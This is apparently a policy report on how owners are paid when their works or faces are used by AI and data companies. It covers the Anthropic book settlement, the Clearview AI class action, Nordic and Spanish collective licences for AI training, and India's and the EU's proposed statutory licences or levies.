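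Each condition made the case easier to run for half a million books at once. An ISBN leads to a catalogue entry and from there to a registration record with the owner's name. Registration within five years creates a presumption that the facts in the certificate are true, so the court wouldn't have to hear evidence about each book's ownership from scratch. The remaining condition determines whether an owner can get statutory damages, which range from 200 to 150,000 dollars a work and don't require proof of financial loss.

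The conditions also selected owners who were already easy to find. American copyright exists without registration, and many authors never register. Several Italian publishers, including Garzanti and Longanesi, asked the court to widen the class or the list. Some authors missed out because their publishers had not registered their books, even though their contracts required it. According to the Authors Guild, Macmillan has offered to compensate its authors for awards they lost this way. India's proposed licence for AI training would also make registration a condition of payment.

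The settlement releases claims only for listed works, so owners of unlisted works can still sue. For most of them this right is probably worth little. Without timely registration they can't get statutory damages, so they would have to prove how much money one pirated copy cost them. If they lost only the price of a book, they would recover less than the $550 an hour charged by the lawyer with the lowest rate on the authors' team.

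### What it took to reach the owners

The settlement administrator, JND Legal Administration, began with data from the Copyright Office and a commercial ISBN database, then added contact details from authors' groups, more than 170 publishers, Amazon and web searches. It mailed letters in envelopes that carried the court's name so that people would not mistake them for junk mail. It then sent emails and reminder postcards and ran about 100 million online advertisements.

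The results appear in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), which Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín signed on 20 July 2026 after taking over the case:

| | Works | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| On the Works List | 482,460 | 100% |
| At least one notice sent and not returned | 480,114 | 99.5% |
| Claimed by 16 April 2026 | 440,490 | 91.3% |
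| Opted out on time | 1,802 | 0.4% |

The 99.5% is a share of books, not people. JND wrote to 594,945 potential class members, and its notices to 88,751 of them, about 15%, were returned. A book counts as reached if the notice got to its publisher, even if the author had moved. It counts as claimed if either the publisher or the author files a claim.

Even so, the claims rate is very high for a class action. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) cites estimates that participation averages below 10%. The prospect of about $3,000 a book must have helped, and presumably so did publishers who could claim for many titles at once. Many owners claimed very late. Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that the rate was only 54% in the lawyers' filing of 19 March, eleven days before the deadline.

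Only 350 valid opt-outs arrived on time. That leaves at least 37,800 books for which a notice apparently got through but nobody claimed the money or opted out. Their owners probably did not make a considered decision to release Anthropic without payment. An heir may have thrown away the letter, or an email may have gone to an account that nobody opens. The settlement still binds these owners. They are a small minority, whereas about a third of the rightholders the Carnegie Mellon librarian found never answered her, but she was asking for permission, while JND was offering money.

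JND expected its work to cost about 15 million dollars, which is 1% of the fund. Divided over the list, this comes to

15,000,000 / 482,460 ≈ 31 dollars a work.

That is less than the 48 dollars a book at Carnegie Mellon, but it is a poor guide to the cost of tracing unregistered owners. Every book on the list had a catalogue number and a government record of its owner, which somebody else had paid to create. Publishers and authors' groups supplied many addresses from their own files. An administrator looking for the author of an old forum post would have none of these records. The 31 dollars also excludes the lawyers' fee of 101.6 million dollars, which adds about 210 dollars a work. The lawyers had to establish what Anthropic had downloaded.

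The claims process could help find owners who are harder to trace, because an owner who files a claim must name any other owners she knows of, and the administrator then looks for them and writes to them. If an approved claim shows that several people are due money, the administrator sends a cheque to each, including those who never filed. So a publisher's claim can lead to a payment to an author whom the first letter missed. Money from uncashed cheques goes to the book's other owners, any money still left goes to the other books in the settlement, and none returns to Anthropic.

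This does give claimants a financial interest in others not filing claims. If claims had stopped at the March figure, each claimed book would have earned around $4,876, according to the Authors Guild. Co-owners of a book can also compete for the same money, and in September Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) warned that publishers were making incorrect claims on authors' payouts. The default for most books is an even split between author and publisher. If they can't agree on another split, a court-appointed lawyer decides.

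The settlement's official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, scheduled the first payments for the week of 23 November 2026. Owners of undisputed books were to receive $2,203.56 a work, about 70% of the total. The remaining 30% will come from Anthropic's last payment into the fund. Anthropic's stock market listing in November brought that payment forward, and it is due within 30 days of the listing.

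### What the objectors wanted

The court received 54 objections or comments. Many said the payment was too low, since the law allows up to $150,000 per work. Judge Martínez-Olguín answered that the class could also have won nothing at trial, and that $3,000 is four times the $750 that courts most often award. Others complained about the notice. In her order, the judge described its 99.5% reach as within the 70% to 95% range that the federal courts' research body considers reasonable, although it is above that range.

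The judge did make an exception for two co-authors who had missed the opt-out deadline, and let them leave the class. One said he had never received the notice. The other, his aunt, lives in Mexico, couldn't understand the English text, and was recovering from a stroke. The judge refused an entertainment lawyer in Beverly Hills who asked to leave months late even though he had been sent three mailings at his correct address. Both decisions seem fair, but the co-authors got their exception only because a friend happened to tell the aunt about the case.

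Other objectors wanted more books on the list. The judge rejected their objections because people outside a class have no standing to object to its settlement, and because the settlement did not affect their claims. Authors Alliance observes in *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) that the most substantial objections came from people in this position. Being excluded preserved their claims, but it also left them with no say in which books the lawyers included.

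Some authors asked for rules for the future, such as a licensing scheme, credit to sources in Claude's answers or the deletion of models. The judge said these requests went beyond the case. The settlement releases claims over the downloading and copying of listed books before 25 August 2025. It doesn't release claims about Anthropic's later conduct or what its models produce. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, unless the law requires it to keep them as evidence.

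### A class made of faces

Clearview AI collects photographs from public websites, including social media accounts, and uses software to turn each face into a set of measurements. When a customer uploads a picture of a stranger, the software finds other pictures with matching measurements and links to the pages where they appeared. Those pages often reveal the person's name, friends or religion. The National Law Review reports that the collection has more than 60 billion images. Clearview once served private companies too, but it now serves only government agencies and their contractors.

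Lawyers filed several class actions after *The New York Times* exposed Clearview in January 2020, and a federal court in Illinois combined them. The nationwide class consisted of everyone in the United States whose biometric data is or was in the database. According to a court document quoted in Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*, the class covered virtually anyone whose face had been posted online. A face in the background of a party photograph has no identifier like a book's ISBN, and people have no register to check whether they belong to the class. The surest test would be for Clearview to search for their faces.

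Many class members had no strong claim because their states had no law on biometric data. Illinois had a strict opt-in law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before a company collects a scan of someone's face geometry, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. A company that scrapes strangers' photographs can't meet these conditions because it doesn't know whom to ask. The law makes no exception for people who are hard to find, so the company has to leave them out of its database.

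The act also lets individuals sue for 1,000 dollars for a negligent violation and 5,000 dollars for a reckless or intentional one. Facebook had agreed to pay 650 million dollars in a similar case, but Clearview was valued at only about 225 million dollars in January 2024. Successful claims of 1,000 dollars each from 225,000 people, less than 2% of the population of Illinois, would have used up the company's entire value.

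### A stake in the company

The parties agreed to pay the class with a share of Clearview. Schaack (2025), in *Injury Equity*, calls this a "future stakes settlement" and describes it as a way to recover damages from companies with no cash to pay a judgment. The class would receive the value of a 23% stake if Clearview went public, merged or was sold. Alternatively, a retired judge looking after the class's interests could sell the stake or, until September 2027, demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval. The stake was worth about $51.75 million at the January 2024 valuation.

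Each class member in Illinois would get ten shares of this money. Members in California, New York and Virginia, whose state laws gave them weaker claims, would get five, and everyone else would get one. Suppose 100,000 people claimed in Illinois, 100,000 in the other three states and 300,000 in the rest of the country. They would hold 1.8 million shares, worth $28.75 each before legal fees. An Illinois resident would get $287.50, a Californian $143.75 and a Texan $28.75. Because the total is fixed, giving Illinois residents more would leave less for people elsewhere.

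The district court approved the settlement in March 2025, and two members of the nationwide class appealed. Public Citizen, the advocacy group that represented them, argued that the deal in effect required people to endorse the activity they were suing over, possibly for no money. Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview’s US biometric data privacy lawsuits* reports that the attorneys general of 24 states and the District of Columbia supported the two members. According to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025), the states said a fair deal had to stop Clearview from using class members' data, or at least let everyone in the nationwide class opt out of the database.

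The appeal court cancelled the approval on 13 July 2026, mostly for a different reason. Hamilton (2026) explained for the court in *In re Clearview AI* that every class representative who accepted the deal lived in one of the four favoured states. Nobody in the negotiations represented only the people who would get a single share. Their claims were probably weaker, but the court had no way to know whether they were worth a tenth of an Illinois claim or a fifth. Only a representative with their own lawyer could have bargained over the ratio.

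Hamilton also noticed that all eight original representatives had refused the settlement, and that the lead lawyers then replaced them with four people who accepted it. He called this a potential red flag and told the district court to look into the reasons. The absent class members couldn't consent themselves, so the original representatives' refusal is a serious problem for any claim that the class agreed through its representatives.

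The objectors lost on the other points. The court did not think a fair settlement had to restrict Clearview's business, partly because the claims outside Illinois were speculative and an earlier settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) already restricted it. The court also did not think the uncertain value of the stake ruled out a settlement. A retired judge who mediated the talks had testified that Clearview couldn't pay even tens of millions of dollars, and in a bankruptcy the class might have got almost nothing. The parties may therefore return with a similar deal and better representation. More than six years after the first lawsuits, Clearview owes the class no payment until a court approves a deal.

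### Orders from European and British regulators

The GDPR lets European regulators fine a company and order it to stop on their own authority, so they didn't need a class. Making Clearview obey has been much harder than issuing the orders. France's data protection authority fined the company 20 million euros in October 2022 and told it to stop collecting the data of people in France and to delete what it had. The following year, the authority added 5.2 million euros because Clearview had not shown that it had complied. The Italian and Greek authorities also each fined Clearview 20 million euros in 2022.

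When the Dutch authority fined Clearview 30.5 million euros in September 2024, it said that the earlier fines did not seem to have changed the company's conduct and that it would examine whether the directors could be personally liable. The Austrian privacy group noyb also targeted individuals in October 2025, when it filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. Clearview has no office in the EU, so regulators there have little to seize.

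In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office fined Clearview about 7.5 million pounds in May 2022 and ordered it to delete the data of UK residents. A tribunal overturned the decision in October 2023, ruling that British data protection law did not apply to Clearview's work for foreign law enforcement agencies. Two years later, with the order still not in effect, a higher tribunal disagreed and sent the case back for a decision on the company's other arguments.

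### Payment after the fact

Both settlements resemble a liability rule, since the companies took the material first and agreed on a price later. There is a good argument that such a price can provide some of the protection that consent does. If a developer expects to pay 3,000 dollars for pirating a book that it could buy for 20, it will buy the book. The copyright owner doesn't have to find the developer or refuse permission, because the threat of a class action protects her in advance. For this to work, the price has to exceed the cost of behaving properly, and the company has to be able to pay it. The Anthropic settlement meets both conditions. Clearview's meets neither very well, because the company has little money and therefore little to lose from a large judgment.

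The threat of a lawsuit also protects people only where the law gives them a claim. Judge Alsup's ruling lets Anthropic train on a book it has lawfully bought, so an author who objects to training itself gained no power to refuse. She could take the money, or opt out and sue over a copy Anthropic had already made. Opting out of a settlement comes too late to decide whether a work is used, so it is only a decision about compensation.

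A class settlement could in principle also permit future uses, which would make it a licence on behalf of people who had never been asked. Google attempted something like this with its book-scanning project, but a New York court rejected the settlement in 2011. The Northern District of California contrasted the Anthropic settlement with Google's, noting that Google's had failed because it would have released future claims. The Anthropic settlement covers only past uses, so owners can still sue over future unauthorised ones. A developer that wants permission for future uses must still search for the owners.

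Wainer points out in *Take It at Face Value* that payments under Clearview's settlement depended on the success of the business that class members had sued to stop. A person who wanted her face out of the database would have received more money if more police forces searched it. As a partial remedy, Schaack suggests letting members sell their shares to one another. Anyone with moral objections could then take cash and leave, though her face would stay in the database.

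Some settlements pay the affected people nothing. In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a privacy settlement over location data in which Google pays $62 million to the lawyers and outside organisations. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Google Privacy Deal With No Class Payouts* reports that class members get nothing because the court agreed that paying them all would be "infeasible". The payment may still deter Google, but it is hard to call it compensation for the people whose data Google used.

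The power to refuse Clearview has come instead from a settlement with the ACLU and from state privacy laws. The settlement bars the company from giving private customers access to its database unless it complies with the Illinois act, and it requires an opt-out programme for Illinois residents. Clearview has since extended the programme to states such as California and Virginia, or stopped doing business in a state, when new privacy laws required it. New York's senate passed a biometric privacy bill in June 2026, but Clearview had not extended the programme there when the appeal court ruled in July. At that point, New Yorkers in the database had received no payment and had no right to opt out.

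## Licences that cover authors who never joined: Spain's withdrawn decree and Nordic practice

Google's book settlement failed in 2011 because it would have licensed future uses of books without asking their copyright owners. Nordic law allows this kind of deal through an *extended collective licence*. An organisation that represents many authors sells permission to use their works, and a statute extends the contract to similar authors who never joined. Spain proposed such licences for AI training in November 2024 and withdrew the proposal ten weeks later. Norway and Denmark have since arranged narrower AI licences.

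### How the contract reaches outsiders

A *collective management organisation*, which licenses works for many rightholders and shares out the income, gets permission from a large number of authors to license a particular use. It then signs an ordinary contract with a user, such as a library. In Denmark, Finland and Norway, a public authority must also approve the organisation. The law then extends the contract to outsiders, meaning non-members who create the same kind of work. The library pays the organisation and can use outsiders' works without having to look for each author.

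*The present, past and future role of Extended Collective Licenses* (Bergstrøm, 2026) describes the protections outsiders get in return. Bergstrøm works for the National Library of Norway, which relies on such licences. Outsiders must get the same terms as members, and an outsider who can show that the library used her work can demand individual payment. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, she must also be able to opt out easily and at any time, and the user then has a reasonable period to stop using the work. Nordic laws did not always include this right. Some lawyers argued that payment was enough protection, and that a single refusal could block a work with many rightholders.

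The licence postpones the search for the short story's owner, who would cost 30 dollars to find. The developer pays the organisation 50 cents and uses the story, and the organisation can look for the owner afterwards. But it has a good reason not to look, because spending 30 dollars to deliver 50 cents would waste other authors' money. The owner can still come forward if she learns of the use, but learning of it is a particular problem for foreign authors who never joined. Organisations commonly spend some of their income on stipends and other collective purposes, and EU rules allow this for some of the money they cannot distribute.

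Nordic lawmakers took the idea from labour law, where unions and employers' organisations settle terms collectively. They preferred it to a compulsory licence because the authors' organisation can turn down a bad offer, and the law extends a licence to non-members only if the organisation has signed one.

### Voluntary licences for AI

A voluntary collective licence covers only the rightholders who have joined, and it requires no new law. Havlíková (2026), in *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, mentions three early efforts to license works for AI this way. In September 2025 the Swedish music organisation STIM announced what it called the world's first collective AI licence for music. The Copyright Clearance Center has introduced a collective AI licence in the United States, and Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency has announced a licence for training generative AI.

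Havlíková gives no uptake figures for any of them, but she quotes a 2025 survey of EU governments which found that collective licensing for AI training "remains rare in the EU". Large companies have mostly made deals directly with each other, and the British Film Institute counted more than 79 such agreements worldwide between March 2023 and February 2025. Havlíková argues that small and independent creators often lack the knowledge or time to join a collective scheme.

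Extending a licence to outsiders solves that problem but does not guarantee a buyer. The Council of the European Union's *Policy questionnaire regarding lessons learned on Article 15 of the CDSM Directive* (2025) covers a similar experiment with press publishers. Several countries let organisations license news to online platforms on behalf of both members and outsiders, but some of these countries reported no agreements or no approved organisation. In one country, the culture ministry rejected the proposed prices, several publishers withdrew from the organisation, and the organisation asked the government to revoke its authorisation.

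### What Nordic countries have used them for

The Nordic countries first used extended licences for broadcasting in the 1960s, then for photocopying in schools and later in other institutions. These uses were already happening on a large scale, and nobody could realistically ask each rightholder for permission.

Norway's Bookshelf, which began in 2009, is probably the closest older parallel to AI training, because it covers whole books in bulk. The National Library has digitised its entire book collection. Under a licence from Kopinor, the Norwegian organisation for printed works, anyone with a Norwegian internet address can read books published up to 2005. Bergstrøm cites a library announcement that 400,000 books are available this way. At the British Library's manual rate of four hours a book, clearing the rights to that many would take one person 800 years of work, although some are presumably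 old enough to be out of copyright. Kopinor's *Bookshelf agreement* puts the number of books ever published in Norway at close to 700,000.

Finland's National Gallery has had a similar licence since 2014 for art and photographs by Finnish artists. It paid a lump sum for the whole remaining copyright term, and pays another each year for new acquisitions. Authors and artists can opt out of the Norwegian and Finnish schemes, but Bergstrøm reports that Finnish artists rarely do.

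But he does not say how many refusals there were or how much money failed to reach its owner. As with website opt-outs, rare refusals are weak evidence of agreement. A figure for unpaid money could also mislead, because a grant programme can spend the entire fee every year and leave no undistributed balance even if most outsiders receive nothing. Kopiosto's *Frequently asked questions about the AI extension* explains that this Finnish organisation passes its copying income to member organisations, which distribute it partly as grants and awards.

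### The first extended licences for AI

Denmark approved its first extended licence for AI on 8 December 2025. The culture ministry's letter of approval, *Godkendelse af Tekst & Node i henhold til ophavsretsloven* (Kulturministeriet, 2025), allows the organisation Tekst & Node to license copying of Danish texts into AI tools that schools, companies and public institutions use internally. The approval lasts until December 2029, and any rightholder can forbid the use of their works. It excludes foreign rightholders, though Tekst & Node has asked to include them once it has agreements with its counterparts abroad. The licence is for people who paste an article into a chatbot to get a summary, a much narrower use than training a general model. In a separate approval for an online encyclopedia, Kulturministeriet (2026) recorded that the agreement does not allow any use with generative AI.

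On 19 December 2025, Norway's National Library agreed to pay Kopinor 45 million kroner a year to train Norwegian language models on newspaper text more than a year old. The library may give away the models but not the text. It forbids users of the models to deliberately recreate the training material or to offer services whose main purpose is to replace the newspapers (National Library of Norway, 2026).

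Under Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026), the library may use outsiders' articles only if the Norwegian Industrial Property Office approves Kopinor as a representative organisation for this purpose. If the law on extended licences turns out not to cover the agreed use, the library and Kopinor will split the cost of outsiders' claims equally. Kopinor takes on other claims over use the library has paid for.

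An author can withdraw her articles without affecting anyone else's. But the library is paying for a collection that represents Norwegian newspapers by volume, language, genre and period, and the agreement allows the library to demand new terms or end the deal if enough rightholders leave. A large group of refusers could therefore end the payments to everyone else.

### Spain's draft decree

Spain's proposal was much broader. The Ministry of Culture published it on 19 November 2024 and accepted comments until 10 December. It would have let organisations license the copying of protected works for general-purpose AI models, and the ministry would have certified that each organisation was representative enough. The Spanish government also planned an open model trained in all the languages of Spain.

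The legal basis was Article 12 of the 2019 directive, which lets EU countries introduce extended licences in well-defined areas where asking each rightholder for permission is so onerous and impractical that a licence is unlikely. According to *A first look at the Spanish proposal to introduce ECL* (Nobre, 2024), the government expected many rightholders to opt out of the data mining exception, which would hold back Spanish AI. It also assumed that many of them would accept training if they were paid.

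Writers disputed that assumption. The European Writers' Council's *SPAIN* (2025) reports a survey that three Spanish writers' associations sent to more than 9,000 writers. Only about 800 (9%) replied, so the results probably overrepresent writers with strong views. Of those who replied, 96.5% thought training required the author's express authorisation, and 49.9% would refuse even if paid. Even if the results are representative, about half did not rule out a paid licence, so the government may have been right that many would agree. But an extended licence would also have covered the writers who would refuse, until each of them opted out.

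The Writers' Council understood the decree as giving authors ten working days to opt out, and called this clearly insufficient. In Havlíková's account, the ten days were the time developers had to stop using a work after its owner opted out. Her reading fits better with the directive, which requires that rightholders be able to opt out at any time.

Bustamante (2025), in *Interruption of adoption of draft royal decree*, describes a broad campaign under the slogan "not like this", which included stage directors, book translators and illustrators. The harshest critics feared that technology companies would use the licences to legalise copying they had already done without permission or payment. The only supporter Bustamante names is SGAE, a collecting society for authors and publishers that might have sold such licences itself, and even SGAE wanted stronger protection for authors.

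Nobre, who works for COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain, objected from the opposite side of the copyright debate. She was concerned that the licence would cover works that developers could already mine without paying, and she wanted it to apply only when a rightholder had opted out of the exception.

The ministry stopped the project at the end of January 2025 and promised a dialogue with the cultural sector. No replacement seems to have followed. Havlíková's 2026 account mentions only the withdrawn draft, and Digital Policy Alert's *Extended Collective Licensing for the use of copyrighted works*, a legislative tracker, lists no step after the consultation closed. (The tracker also misses the withdrawal, so it is not strong evidence.)

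### National borders and double opt-outs

A better draft would have run into the same limits of EU law. A licence under Article 12 is valid only in the country that grants it, so a developer who copies works in several countries would need a licence from a different organisation in each. The European Commission considered cross-border licences in 2021 and decided it was too early to propose them. A Spanish licence would also offer little to a company that does all its copying in California, and Wyber (2026), in *Apply AI?*, a post for the library and research group Knowledge Rights 21, points out that most of the training relevant to copyright takes place outside Europe.

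National licences also cannot override the data mining exception in Article 4, because the exception comes from EU law. If the EU's judges accept that Article 4 covers AI training, as Szpunar's reasoning suggests, an author's position would depend on two separate opt-outs:

| What the author has done | May a developer with the licence train on her work? | What she is due |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes, under Article 4 | Nothing |
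| Opted out of Article 4 only | Yes, under the licence | A share of the fee |
| Opted out of both | No | Nothing |

Foged (2026) explains in *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining* that in Denmark, an author who says nothing allows unpaid use of her work under the exception but can still claim payment under the licence. Danish publishers' and composers' organisations have urged their members to opt out of the exception, so many of those members are in the second row.

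Untraceable authors are mostly in the first row. An heir who doesn't know about her copyright hasn't published a machine-readable objection, so the developer needs no licence from her and owes her nothing. Lawmakers designed the extended licence for people nobody could find, but it would then pay only those who had already objected once. But if courts accept an opt-out that a web platform adds by default, the platform's users would move to the second row without knowing about either the exception or the licence.

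### Taking a work out of a trained model

The opt-out from an extended licence works well for the Bookshelf, because the library can take a book off its website in minutes. A language model has no separate part that contains one book. During training, each batch of text slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and later batches change the same numbers again. The developer can delete the book from the training data, but the only dependable way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without it. Filters can stop a model from repeating some passages, but Havlíková notes that they cannot eliminate the risk. A Munich court has found that memorising and reproducing training text can infringe copyright.

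This makes the ten working days in the Spanish draft hard to interpret. A developer could remove a work from its data set in that time. But if "cease using" also meant withdrawing any model trained on the work, one refusal could force the developer to retrain a model that millions of people use, and a second refusal the next week could force it to start again. The draft did not specify what should happen to models already on the market. Developers could hold refusals until the next planned training run, but if they retrained once a year and refusals arrived evenly, authors would wait six months on average.

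Under Norway's agreement, opting out affects only future training. Rightholders can also list articles for deletion, for reasons such as defamation or privacy, and the National Library must clear the listed items from its data every three months. But even if Kopinor ended the whole agreement, models that the library had already trained and shared would remain available. A journalist who first hears of the agreement in 2028 can keep her articles out of the next model but not out of those already released, for which she has a right to payment instead. These rules may be as good as the technology allows, but they make it important that outsiders hear about a licence before training begins, and outsiders are the people organisations find hardest to reach.

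### Charging for uses the law already allows

An organisation can also sell licences that users don't need. In *Licensing works for AI*, Still (2026), an adviser at Finland's finance ministry, asks whether Nordic organisations do this for AI uses that a copyright exception already allows, and whether this complies with the EU directive that governs how they do business. She starts from the principle that nobody needs permission for a use clearly within an exception, although the exact limits of the data mining exceptions remain uncertain.

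Organisations differ in how they treat the exceptions. In Stim's *Position on licensing of generative AI*, the Nordic music organisations say that developing any AI model requires a licence. That is hard to reconcile with Article 4 if the article covers training, because a developer would then need no licence for a song whose owner had not opted out. Kopiosto is more careful. Since January 2026, its licence for companies and public bodies has allowed staff to enter articles and images into internal AI tools. The licence expressly excludes text and data mining, and Kopiosto tells customers that the law permits mining unless the rightholder has prohibited it.

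Whether that distinction works depends on what counts as mining. Kopiosto describes it as automated analysis that produces information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Asking an AI tool to find the common themes in fifty trade articles seems to fit this description, while asking it to translate one article does not. Kopiosto charges per employee, at a rate that varies by industry, and is raising the rate over two years to reflect the use of AI. A company whose staff only made requests like the first would pay the same as one that needed the permission. Wyber makes a similar complaint on behalf of researchers and businesses, who may have to pay again to use AI on material they can already lawfully read.

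Overcharging would not necessarily hurt outsiders, since an author who gets nothing under Article 4 would gain if the organisation persuaded companies to pay anyway. But if the organisation spends the money on grants that only its members think to apply for, companies would be paying in the name of outsiders who never benefit.

### Representing people who never chose the organisation

These licences depend on the claim that the organisation can speak for non-members. Bergstrøm describes two tests for this in Nordic law, one of numbers and one of competence. Danish and Norwegian law require the organisation to represent a substantial number of the rightholders, and Finnish and Swedish law refer to a majority, but in practice none of the four countries insists on more than half. Competence includes stable administration, the ability to distribute money and agreements with counterparts abroad.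 The Danish ministry noted in its approval of the AI licence that Tekst & Node had explained how it was representative, but the approval contains no membership figure.

Whether an organisation passes the test of numbers depends on which authors are counted. Suppose an organisation has 50,000 members among a country's 60,000 published writers. It represents 83% of them, which gives it a strong claim to license books. If the licence instead covered all text on the web, including posts by another 5 million people, it would represent about 1% of the authors. Nobody can calculate the actual percentage for web text, because nobody knows how many authors there are. The Norwegian agreement largely avoids this difficulty by covering only newspapers, whose publishers and journalists have long had their own associations. Spain's draft, by contrast, covered every kind of protected work that an AI developer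 might want.

The number of members matters, the argument goes, because members have to live with the contract they negotiate, so terms that many of them accept will often suit outsiders in the same position. Outsiders also get the same terms as the members who negotiated them, unlike the nationwide class in the Clearview case. Dissatisfied members can leave, as the press publishers did when they brought down their country's licensing scheme.

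The argument is much stronger for price than for permission. A member and an outsider who both write crime novels probably want a similar fee for a photocopied page, but they may well disagree about whether to help train a machine that writes crime novels. People who join a licensing organisation have already shown they are willing to license, so they are not a representative sample on that question. In Spain, nearly half of the writers who answered the survey would have refused at any price, while a collecting society backed the decree. An organisation could survey outsiders as well as members before it signs, and license only uses that few of them reject.

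Newspaper journalists and novelists at least have organisations that could carry out such a survey. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that even a well-functioning licensing market cannot reach most of the content developers use to train AI models. Much of that content comes from people who never thought of themselves as authors, and it is hard to think of an organisation that could claim to represent everyone who has posted on a forum.

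## Payment without permission: India's blanket licence and the proposed European levy

A legislature could permit developers to use forum posts and make them pay for it, even though no organisation can sign a licence for everyone who has posted. A *statutory licence* is a permission that the law grants in return for payment. Unlike an extended collective licence, it needs no agreement from an authors' organisation, and rightholders cannot opt out. An Indian government committee proposed one for AI training in December 2025, and the policy group Open Future proposed something close to it for the EU in November 2026. Neither proposal has become law.

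### India's blanket licence

India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) set up the committee in April 2025. Most of the technology companies it consulted wanted an exception that would let them train for free, while everyone from the content industry wanted voluntary licences. DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025) sets out the committee's compromise, under which developers would get access to everything and owners would get paid but lose the right to refuse.

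A developer could train on any copyrighted work it had accessed lawfully. Once it earned money from the model, it would pay a percentage of its revenue to a new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training. According to IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), a summary from an EU agency, the percentage would apply to global gross revenue. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and courts could review it. The collective's members would be rightholders' organisations, one for each class of works. Each would divide its share among people who had registered their works with it, including non-members.

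At 1%, a company with $10 billion in revenue would pay $100 million, whether it had trained on one Indian novel or on all of them. The bill is easy to calculate because nobody has to count copies, but the calculation doesn't identify who should receive the money. An heir who doesn't know she owns a copyright won't register it, so the developer would use her story and other people would collect the royalty. Registration also determined who got paid in the Anthropic settlement, but the owners of unlisted books at least kept their right to sue.

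The licence would also cover past training. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation, at an Indian law school, objects in its *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* that the requirement of lawful access would apply only to future training. A company that had trained on pirated books could then clear itself of liability by paying the same royalty as everyone else.

### Why the committee stopped asking

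The committee opposed voluntary licences mostly because of transaction costs. It thought that material on the internet might belong to a billion owners. If finding each of them cost 30 dollars, the search alone would cost 30 billion. It also argued that newcomers would have to buy licences for material that established companies already hold, and that the works of owners who refused would be missing from the data, which could bias the models.

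The committee also cited the US Copyright Office as having concluded that voluntary licensing cannot scale to AI training, which overstates the office's view. US Copyright Office's *Generative AI Training* (2025) says that voluntary licences may work for popular music and stock photographs, where developers can license valuable content in bulk, but that growth in the licensing market doesn't prove such licences can meet every training need. This leaves room for voluntary licences in some fields and a different solution in others. India's proposal would treat all fields alike. Copyright Alliance (2026), which speaks for American copyright owners, calls it "one-size-fits-all" and argues that compulsory licences severely devalue works.

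The committee rejected an opt-out because it would mainly help large companies. Small creators often don't know they can object, can't check whether a developer ignored them, and lose control of a work once somebody strips the metadata from a copy. On European websites, platform defaults account for many of the objections, which is consistent with this. The committee's argument about transparency is less convincing. It said that opt-outs are largely ineffective unless developers fully disclose their training data, and that requiring this disclosure could hold back innovation. But its own scheme would make developers file a form detailing their data sets. Developers might not have to disclose everything on the form, but if it doesn't identify works, it won't help much in dividing the money.

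Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, had representatives on the committee and dissented. It wanted to allow free data mining, including for commercial purposes. Owners would be able to opt out through a machine-readable notice on public web pages and through contract terms for everything else. The proposal is close to Article 4 of the EU directive and, like it, would leave untraceable owners unpaid.

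In July 2026 an Indian court used the argument about costs to reach a result closer to Nasscom's position. The news agency ANI had asked the Delhi High Court for an interim injunction against OpenAI over its use of ANI's articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. Justice Amit Bansal refused, Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. The judge said developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if training required licences from multiple sources. He also found, provisionally, that OpenAI's training counted as fair dealing, an Indian copyright exception for purposes such as private use and research. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, call the decision India's first ruling on whether developers infringe copyright by training language models on protected works.

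The cost of many licences is a good reason not to require them, but not a reason to reject a single payment to one body, so the judge's economic reasoning is compatible with the committee's proposal. His finding on fair dealing is a bigger problem for the proposal. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation had already argued that a developer who does not infringe copyright cannot be forced into a licence, so Parliament would have to create a duty to pay that applied even to fair dealing. The ruling is provisional, though, and rests on the facts of ANI's case.

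The committee had promised a second paper within two months of the first, on who owns AI output and who is liable when it infringes copyright. In October, Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that the committee had not yet prepared it. Without it, a developer that paid for the licence wouldn't know who was liable if its model reproduced a page from a novel.

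### A levy on access to models

A briefing for the European Parliament (2025) also favoured a statutory licence for Europe. Its author, whom PYMNTS identifies as the economist Christian Peukert, judged it the best of the politically realistic options under most of the assumptions he tested. He also found that users, rather than AI companies, would bear most of the cost of the royalties. Complete Music Update's *EU report says statutory licensing is the best way to balance copyright* (2025) observed that neither AI companies nor copyright owners were asking for this option.

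Open Future has since worked out a more detailed scheme. Any company that sold access in the EU to a model trained on publicly available content would owe a levy, wherever it was based or had trained the model. The Indian licence, by contrast, depends on copying that happens in India, and the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation expects developers to avoid it by training abroad while still selling to Indian users. The levy would cover a company that does all its copying in California, which Spain's extended licence could not have done.

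The company would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from model access into a single fund. In exchange, rightholders would lose the power to reserve publicly available works under Article 4, so developers would no longer have to search for objections. Developers would pay nothing for research or for releasing open-source models, but a company that sold access to an open-source model would pay. The scheme would not cover content behind paywalls, and rightholders could still license the pages a model looks up when it answers a question.

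Most of the fund would go to creators and other rightholders through collective management organisations, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share would go to what Open Future calls the stewards of public content, such as libraries, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. The proposal leaves the size of each share open. The stewards' share deliberately departs from India's scheme, which Open Future's *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025) criticised for paying only rightholders. Creative Commons would move further from India's scheme, with a levy for open information that gives nobody an individual right to payment.

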